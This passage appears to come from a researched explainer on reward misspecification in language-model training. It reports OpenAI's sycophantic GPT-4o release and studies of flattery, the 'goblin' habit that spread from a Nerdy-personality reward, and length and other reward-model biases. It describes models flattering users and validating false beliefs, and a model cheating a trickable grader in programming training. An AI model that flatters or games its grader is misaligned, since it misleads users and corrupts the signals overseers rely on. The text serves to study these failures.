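Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt the model was slightly off. The company says the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Based on interviews with employees, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report instead that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the model validating users with over-the-top language and set up a channel on the company's messaging system to discuss sycophancy.

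OpenAI also ran an A/B test, which gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their behaviour with that of other users. Its measures included thumbs ratings, choices between replies shown side by side, and how much people used the product, so the test relied partly on the same kind of approval as the new reward. It could have exposed a reward that misjudged what users liked, but if users liked flattery, a more flattering model would do better in both training and the test.

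The test also added to the pressure towards user approval. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI tried a handful of candidate models on users, and that the version it released stood out because users preferred its replies and were more likely to come back daily. Picking the best-liked of several models is a form of best-of-n sampling applied to whole models instead of single replies.

The public noticed the flattery almost immediately, likely in part because praise stops seeming sincere once people learn that everyone gets it. When one user mockingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. A compliment on a business plan may be deserved, but it is worthless if every plan gets one, and a rating of a single reply can't account for how ChatGPT responds to other plans.

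OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good results and released the model, a decision it later called wrong. It promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to block releases over bad behaviour even when A/B tests look good.

### Whether people prefer agreement to accuracy

Researchers had found signs before 2025 that raters prefer replies that agree with the user. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to label 15,000 pairs of replies from Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons on 23 features, then used the features to predict which reply the rater had chosen. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors, but no feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points. Truthful replies were also more likely to be chosen.

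The researchers then wrote replies to users who stated one of 266 misconceptions. The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive reply that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95 per cent of the time. The comparison was uneven because the corrections gave no reasons. Corrections that gave reasons usually scored higher than the agreeable replies, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable reply still scored higher 45 per cent of the time.

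Crowdworkers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. However, they were judging corrections of someone else's mistake, while a user who presses the thumbs-down button may be rejecting a correction of their own mistake.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues partly defend human raters. They point out that agreeing with a user who is right is not sycophancy. In three datasets of comparisons, raters chose the more agreeable of two replies more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points. Ties were the most common result, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate.

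On moral and interpersonal claims that the researchers classed as invalid, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on replies to their own prompts. It was −2.3 points in Community Alignment, which was collected from annotators in five countries. Thumbs ratings are more like Chatbot Arena votes than like recruited annotators' labels, so they may be a worse source of reward than ordinary comparison labels.

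Replacing users with a grader model doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also trained a small model with rubrics that emphasised values such as supportiveness and empathy. This model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that de-emphasised those values.

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot that treated their actions as either justified or unjustified. People who talked to the supportive version rated themselves 25 per cent more in the right and were 10 per cent less willing to apologise or make amends. Cheng, Lee and colleagues' preprint (2025) reports that they also rated its replies 9 per cent higher for quality and their likelihood of using it again 13 per cent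 higher. The comparison probably exaggerates the effect of flattery, because the other version condemned people instead of giving a balanced view.

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different sets of instructions and had a simulated user repeatedly challenge its answers to factual questions. The version told to put accuracy first ended up right 81.9 per cent of the time, compared with 59.6 per cent for the version without special instructions and 8.7 per cent for the most sycophantic version. When 200 people discussed policy questions with these versions, they rated their satisfaction at an average of 3.76 out of 5 for the accuracy-first version and 4.41 for the version without special instructions.

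The researchers measured accuracy in a separate test, so the participants did not knowingly prefer wrong answers. They may also have disliked how the accurate version expressed disagreement, more than the disagreement itself. Making the model more sycophantic than usual did not significantly raise its ratings, but with only about 50 people per version, the study could easily have missed a small preference that an A/B test at OpenAI's scale would detect. The result is therefore only weak evidence that approval has a ceiling.

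### Approval now and endorsement later

A thumbs-up records that someone liked a reply soon after reading it. They may judge the reply differently once they know the facts and have lived with the results, but the developer doesn't get that later judgement. It may come minutes later for a piece of code, or years later for advice about a marriage or a business.

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for this difference in more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. They used a classifier to find conversations that risked giving users false beliefs, making value judgements for them or leading them to act against their own values. These conversations were rated thumbs-up more often than average. But the rate was well below average when there were signs that users had already acted or judged against their values. Some of these users had sent messages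 that Claude drafted and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

This is suggestive but does not show that the same people changed their minds. The classifier often used regret as one sign of these cases, so the low ratings partly reflect how the cases were selected. The ratings also came only from people who chose to give them.

Users who appeared to have adopted a false belief still gave more thumbs-up ratings than average. People who don't know they have been misled have nothing to regret, so later ratings would be a better standard than immediate ones only if users had learned the relevant facts by then.

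Even people who know the facts may not connect a harm with the chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) had people discuss personal matters with an assigned chatbot every other day for three weeks. Those with a sycophantic chatbot felt better after their conversations than those with a neutral one, and they felt increasingly understood by it. But they reported lower satisfaction with their real-life social interactions (5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70). The difference is small and needs replication, but ratings of the conversations would not have revealed it.

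These results complicate the remedy in OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, which said that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and promised to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. Return visits can't be the measure of satisfaction, because people came back more often to the April version. A survey after three weeks might also favour the sycophantic chatbot, if its questions were only about the chatbot.

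*RLHS* (2025) proposes showing evaluators the likely consequences of a reply before they rate it. A separate model predicts what the user would do next and how that would turn out. An evaluator judging praise for the weak business plan might see a prediction that the business fails. The prediction could be wrong, but the chatbot doesn't produce it, so it can't earn a higher rating by making the evaluator too optimistic. The method significantly reduced misalignment in the paper's experiments. Its usefulness as a reward depends on which consequences the simulation includes, and the simulation could easily leave out a slight loss of satisfaction with one's friends.

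### Is it paternalistic to discount users' ratings?

A company that gives less weight to users' ratings replaces their view of what is good for them with its own. Some users clearly want what the ratings reward. Ibrahim and colleagues let 500 people talk to three unlabelled chatbots, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and 54.6 per cent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, not that its advice was better. Futurism's *What Obsession?* recounts that when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, devoted users protested until the company restored the old model for paying subscribers.

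*Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that high ratings for such conversations might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and warns that an AI that substitutes its own values for a user's also disempowers that user.

But users who give a thumbs-up are rating a reply, not deciding how to train a model. Someone who likes hearing that their plan is brilliant usually values the compliment because they think it is honest. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, participants called the sycophantic chatbot "objective" and "fair" about as often as others said this of the critical one. If they would stop valuing its praise once they learned that it praised everyone, then training on their approval does not respect their wishes. One user's thumbs-up for validation also helps shape ChatGPT's replies to other people, including people with delusions, who never agreed to this.

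This answer is weaker when people know what they are getting. A bereaved person who asks for comfort and receives it has not been deceived. *Position: We Need Large Language Models Optimized For Our Well-Being* (2026) distinguishes reassurance from endorsement, so that a model can acknowledge someone's fear without confirming the belief behind it. Developers could let users choose how warm a model is without using their approval to score whether its claims are right. OpenAI has partly done this by offering a choice of personalities, such as "candid" and "friendly".

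Cheng and colleagues found that a friendly tone did not significantly change how replies affected people's judgement of a conflict, which suggests that warmth does little harm by itself. But it may be hard to train for warmth alone. Bhattacharjee and colleagues cite research that found training models to be warmer could make them less accurate and more sycophantic, so a developer who offers a friendlier personality would need to test it for sycophancy separately.

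## A style reward and the word "goblin" in ChatGPT, 2025–2026

ChatGPT offered users a choice of personalities, including one called Nerdy. OpenAI built a reward to encourage it, and several of its models began to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors.

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes the search for the cause. In November 2025, users complained that GPT-5.1 was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked its replies for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had come across the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked colleagues to include them in the check. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175 per cent since GPT-5.1's launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. These increases did not seem alarming until GPT-5.4 brought a bigger one a few months later.

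### Tracing the word to one reward

The second investigation found that the creatures were concentrated in replies to people who had chosen Nerdy. That personality's instructions asked for a "playful and wise AI mentor" who would "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of "goblin". Dividing each share of mentions by the matching share of responses gives

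Nerdy: 66.7 / 2.5 = 26.7

all other responses: 33.3 / 97.5 = 0.342

ratio: 26.7 / 0.342 ≈ 78.

The word "goblin" was therefore about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in other responses. If the model had picked it up from a trend on the internet, its use would have been more even across responses.

The instructions explain part of this gap, since a model told to be playful may choose odd images without being rewarded for them. To find out what training had added, OpenAI used its coding agent, Codex, to compare reinforcement learning outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same task that contained neither. Because the task was the same, a difference in scores could not be due to some subjects leading to both more goblins and higher scores. The Nerdy reward stood out from the other reward signals because it tended to score the outputs with these words higher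 in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

A reward unaffected by the words would still favour them in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not say how many datasets it examined, but the smallest number that gives 76.2 per cent is 21, with 16 in favour. If there were 21 independent datasets, such a reward would favour the words in 16 or more about 1.3 per cent of the time. Among many signals, one could produce a result this extreme by chance, but OpenAI already had reason to suspect this one.

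The comparison doesn't establish that the word itself raised the score. Replies with goblins may also be more playful in other ways, and OpenAI designed the reward to favour playfulness. A direct test would score the same reply with "goblin" and with "bug" in its place. OpenAI doesn't report such a test or the size of the difference in scores.

For training, the distinction hardly matters. Every token in a high-scoring reply shares the credit, so a word that merely tends to accompany high scores becomes more common too. For the repair, it matters a great deal. If the reward favours whimsy in general, suppressing one whimsical word leaves room for others. OpenAI did find other overused creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons, which fits this broader explanation. (Most of the frogs turned out to be legitimate.)

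A rater might reasonably enjoy any one of these replies. The goblins became a fault only through repetition across many conversations.

### How the habit left the Nerdy personality

OpenAI applied the reward only to replies written under the Nerdy instructions. Because a single network writes all the replies, changing its parameters to improve Nerdy replies can also change the others. Such changes depart from the target distribution, which reweights the base model separately for each prompt and so should, in theory, leave other replies unchanged.

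When OpenAI tracked the words during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the Nerdy instructions. For example, if 1 in 100 Nerdy replies and 1 in 8,000 other replies initially mention a goblin, and both rates quadruple, they become 1 in 25 and 1 in 2,000. The word is still 80 times as common under Nerdy, but users who never chose that personality see it four times as often as before.

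Training data can then spread the habit further. Developers reuse some of a model's outputs for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example replies word by word. If those outputs mention goblins more often, fine-tuning teaches the word directly, without any Nerdy reward. The model then uses it more, and its new outputs may become further training examples. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. This supports OpenAI's account of a feedback loop but doesn't show how much of the spread came from the loop and how much from the shared network.

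Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, studied this kind of spread in two small open models. They fine-tuned the models on replies containing the word "Goblin", each time under a single system prompt (the standing instructions that come before a user's message), and then tested them under other prompts. When the training prompt was "You are a helpful assistant", one model mentioned goblins in 60.1 per cent of replies under that prompt and 50.5 per cent under others. When it was a "Playful Mentor" prompt, the habit spread much less, and the gap between the two rates was 61.9 percentage points.

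Across 120 fine-tuned models and four kinds of behaviour, a habit spread more widely when the training prompt produced internal activity similar to the model's default state. This suggests that a distinctive personality such as Nerdy should contain a habit fairly well. But earlier training can undo that containment. When Zhao and colleagues first taught the goblin habit with no system prompt and then taught it again under other prompts, the average gap fell from 63.5 to 4.8 points. Something similar may have happened at OpenAI if goblins had already entered the general training data, though these experiments taught the word by example rather than with a reward.

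### Why GPT-5.5 still had goblins

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, which reduced the creature words in GPT-5.4's replies. It also removed the reward from training and filtered training data containing the words. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it used the words more than GPT-5.4 had, even though it never came with a Nerdy personality.

Employees noticed the goblin references as soon as they tested GPT-5.5 in Codex, and OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them. According to Gizmodo's *‘The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us’*, the instruction appeared twice and also covered "raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures" unless they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". Such an instruction suppresses a habit without removing it from the model, and OpenAI published a command for users who wanted the creatures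 back. OpenAI gave no figures for a model trained entirely without the reward, which would best test its explanation.

Zhao and colleagues tested a way to confine a learned behaviour to one personality. They added a KL penalty only to replies written without a system prompt, which was meant to keep the model close to its original behaviour outside the training prompt while letting it change under that prompt. In the model trained as a helpful assistant, the penalty reduced goblin mentions under other prompts from 50.5 to 6.1 per cent, while mentions under the training prompt rose slightly, to 64.0 per cent.

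They also tried the penalty in reinforcement learning on programming problems, with a grader that the model could trick. With standard training, the model cheated in 49.8 per cent of replies. The new penalty cut this to 0.2 per cent and kept accuracy almost the same, at 44.2 per cent compared with 45.4 per cent for standard training. An ordinary KL penalty also stopped the cheating, but raised accuracy only from 38.0 per cent before training to 40.7 per cent.

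### Length, the most studied spurious feature

The word "goblin" is a spurious feature of the Nerdy reward, meaning that it raises the reward but isn't what people wanted. Statistics alone can't show that a feature is spurious. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* (2026) calls a feature spurious when it is correlated with people's choices for some reason other than the quality of the work. Length is hard to classify because a longer answer may contain more information or only more words.

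Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of the improvement from RLHF was due to length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of comparisons, grouped the replies into 20-token length bands, and compared rewards before and after training within each band. A gain within a band cannot come from a large change in length.

They then replaced the learned reward with one that looked only at length:

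r(y) = 1 − |length(y)/L − 1|

For the WebGPT questions, the target L was 156 tokens, so a reply of that length scored 1 and a reply half as long scored 0.5. The last two columns of the table show how often each trained model beat the original.

| Data | Average tokens before and after RLHF | Share of reward gain not due to length | Wins, learned reward | Wins, length reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
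| WebGPT questions | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Technical questions | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| Conversations | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on a reply's length did about as well as one learned from thousands of comparisons. The language models that judged the replies may be biased towards long answers, but that can't fully explain the result. On WebGPT, choosing the longest of eight replies from the original model gave longer texts than training on the length reward did (141 tokens against 118), yet they won only 48 per cent of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged repetitive padding, so the model had to write more descriptively to make its replies longer.

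Rewarding length alone stops helping with more training. Kim and Seo (2024), in *Rethinking the Role of Proxy Rewards in Language Model Alignment*, trained a model with this reward and scored its outputs with a 34-billion-parameter reward model. The scores rose for about 1,000 steps and then fell, as in the overoptimisation experiments. Singhal and colleagues had trained for at most 400 steps.

Kim and Seo then built a reward whose parts anyone can read. For open-ended questions, it was

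r = (words / 100) × (distinct three-word sequences / all three-word sequences) × relevance to the question.

When two replies are equally relevant, a 400-word reply in which only a quarter of the sequences are distinct scores no higher than a 100-word reply without repetition. For questions with a fixed answer, such as how many films a series has, the researchers dropped the length term and rewarded similarity to a reference answer. With these changes, the large reward model's score kept rising during training. Length is therefore a reasonable proxy on some questions and a spurious feature on others.

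### Searching reward models for other features

One way to find a reward model's unexpected preferences is to have it score every possible reply, which is feasible if the reply is a single token. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) had ten open reward models score every token in their vocabularies, about 128,000 or 256,000 each, as an answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" More common words tended to score higher. When the question asked for the worst thing ever, this held for eight of the ten models even after the researchers allowed for how positive or negative each word was.

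They also compared the models' rankings of some 7,500 things and ideas with 1.8 million choices by visitors to a website. The average rank correlation was 0.29, so a model and the public put two items in the same order roughly 64 per cent of the time. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first. "Black people" came about 200th in the human ranking but about 6,600th on average in the models', similar to the false alarms over identity terms in toxicity scores. The website's visitors were not a representative sample and they saw pictures, so some disagreement is natural. But the models also disagreed with one another; their average correlation was 0.55.

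Some of that disagreement originates before any training on human comparisons. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) found in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* that reward models favour different values depending on the language model they were built from.

Single words reveal little about whole replies. To study whole replies, researchers use matched pairs, which differ in one feature but otherwise say the same thing. If the scores differ, the feature is the likely reason. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) applied this method to five reward models. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is" before correct answers reduced the models' accuracy at choosing the correct answer by an average of 22.6 per cent.

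Researchers also lengthened correct solutions to school mathematics problems from about 171 words to 477. An older reward model favoured the long versions. Several newer models, whose developers had tried to remove that bias, had the opposite bias and were more likely to score a wrong answer above a correct but wordy one.

Matched pairs test a feature that someone has already named. *Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) describes an automated way to propose such features. A language model was given sampled replies with their scores and proposed features that might explain the scores. Other models edited replies to add or remove one feature, changing as little else as possible. A feature counted as a bias if it raised the reward while a judge model judged the version without it better.

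Of 17 candidates that reached the final test, 10 passed. One was putting three spaces between words, which raised the score by an average of 0.41 in an early round, although the judge preferred the spaced version only 3 per cent of the time. Details about an event that never happened raised the score by 2.52. The judge may misjudge some features too, but few people would defend either of these.

In *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models* (2026), Sodhi, Li and colleagues at OpenAI trained a language model to write rubrics that would lead a grader to the same choices as a reward model. According to the rubrics, a reward model trained on the preferences of people similar to ChatGPT's users favoured replies that sounded confident and accepted the user's premise. A grader using the rubrics matched about 76 per cent of that model's choices, so the rubrics could easily miss a quirk that affected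 few replies.

### Removing a feature

Length is the obvious feature to try to remove, but early attempts had serious side effects. Singhal and colleagues balanced their training data so that raters had chosen the longer and the shorter reply equally often. On WebGPT, the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.72 to −0.13. The reward model's accuracy also fell, from 61.5 to 52.6 per cent, which is close to guessing, apparently because it had learned little besides length. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward stopped training from working on two of the three datasets.

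Fein and colleagues instead edited the reward model's internal representation of a reply, a list of numbers h from which it calculates the score. They averaged h over verbose answers and over concise ones, and took the direction p from one average to the other, scaled to length 1. They then removed that direction from every reply:

h′ = h − (p · h) p

This reduced the biases over length and expressions of uncertainty without a significant loss of accuracy on a standard test. It did not work well for sycophancy, which doesn't seem to correspond to a single direction.

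Even a successful removal can cause trouble elsewhere. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a 3-billion-parameter model on the length-controlled reward

r(x, y) − λ × tokens/100.

At λ = 0, training did not change the model's confidence or accuracy. At λ = 4 and λ = 8, its replies became shorter, as intended, but also more confident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions. Confident wording had presumably become an easier way to score well than length.

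Lamparth and colleagues prove that no score on a fixed collection of test replies can show whether a bias has been removed or has moved to another feature, even if the tester knows the true value of every reply. To find out, developers have to train a model or select replies with the corrected reward, then measure several features of the output. The researchers surveyed 30 published methods and found that none came with enough evidence to show that it had worked.

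### Features that nobody thought to check

Most of these methods start from a list of attributes chosen in advance, which would not have included goblins. *BiasReducer* (2026), for example, adjusts a reward model's final weights to reduce its reliance on listed attributes such as length, confidence and sycophancy.

Automatic searches have a related limit. When Wang and colleagues planted artificial biases in a reward model, their system was most likely to propose the right feature if many of the sampled replies had it and many did not. It found the triple spaces only because one sample contained a typing error, which led it to try misspellings, then repeated words, then spacing. *UNMASK* (2026), another automatic search, recovered known biases towards length and formatting in a set of human preferences without being told to look for them. But in one part of the data none of its 95 candidates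 was significant, and the result did not show whether there was nothing to find or the search lacked the terms to describe what was there.

A rare feature also barely affects a reward model's test results. Suppose a word appears in 1 reply in 1,000. Only about 1 comparison in 500 has it in exactly one of the two replies, so even if the reward model gets all of these wrong, its accuracy falls by 0.2 percentage points. Yet if the word adds 0.3 to the reward, then at β = 0.1 the target distribution multiplies the word's odds of appearing by exp(3), or about 20, so it appears in 1 reply in 51.

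After training, a developer can easily find a change in word use by counting every word in the model's replies before and after and looking into the largest differences, without guessing in advance which words to check. This would probably have revealed the increased use of "goblin" before GPT-5.1 was released. It would be less useful for detecting a feature such as unwarranted confidence, which a model can express using any of thousands of ordinary words.
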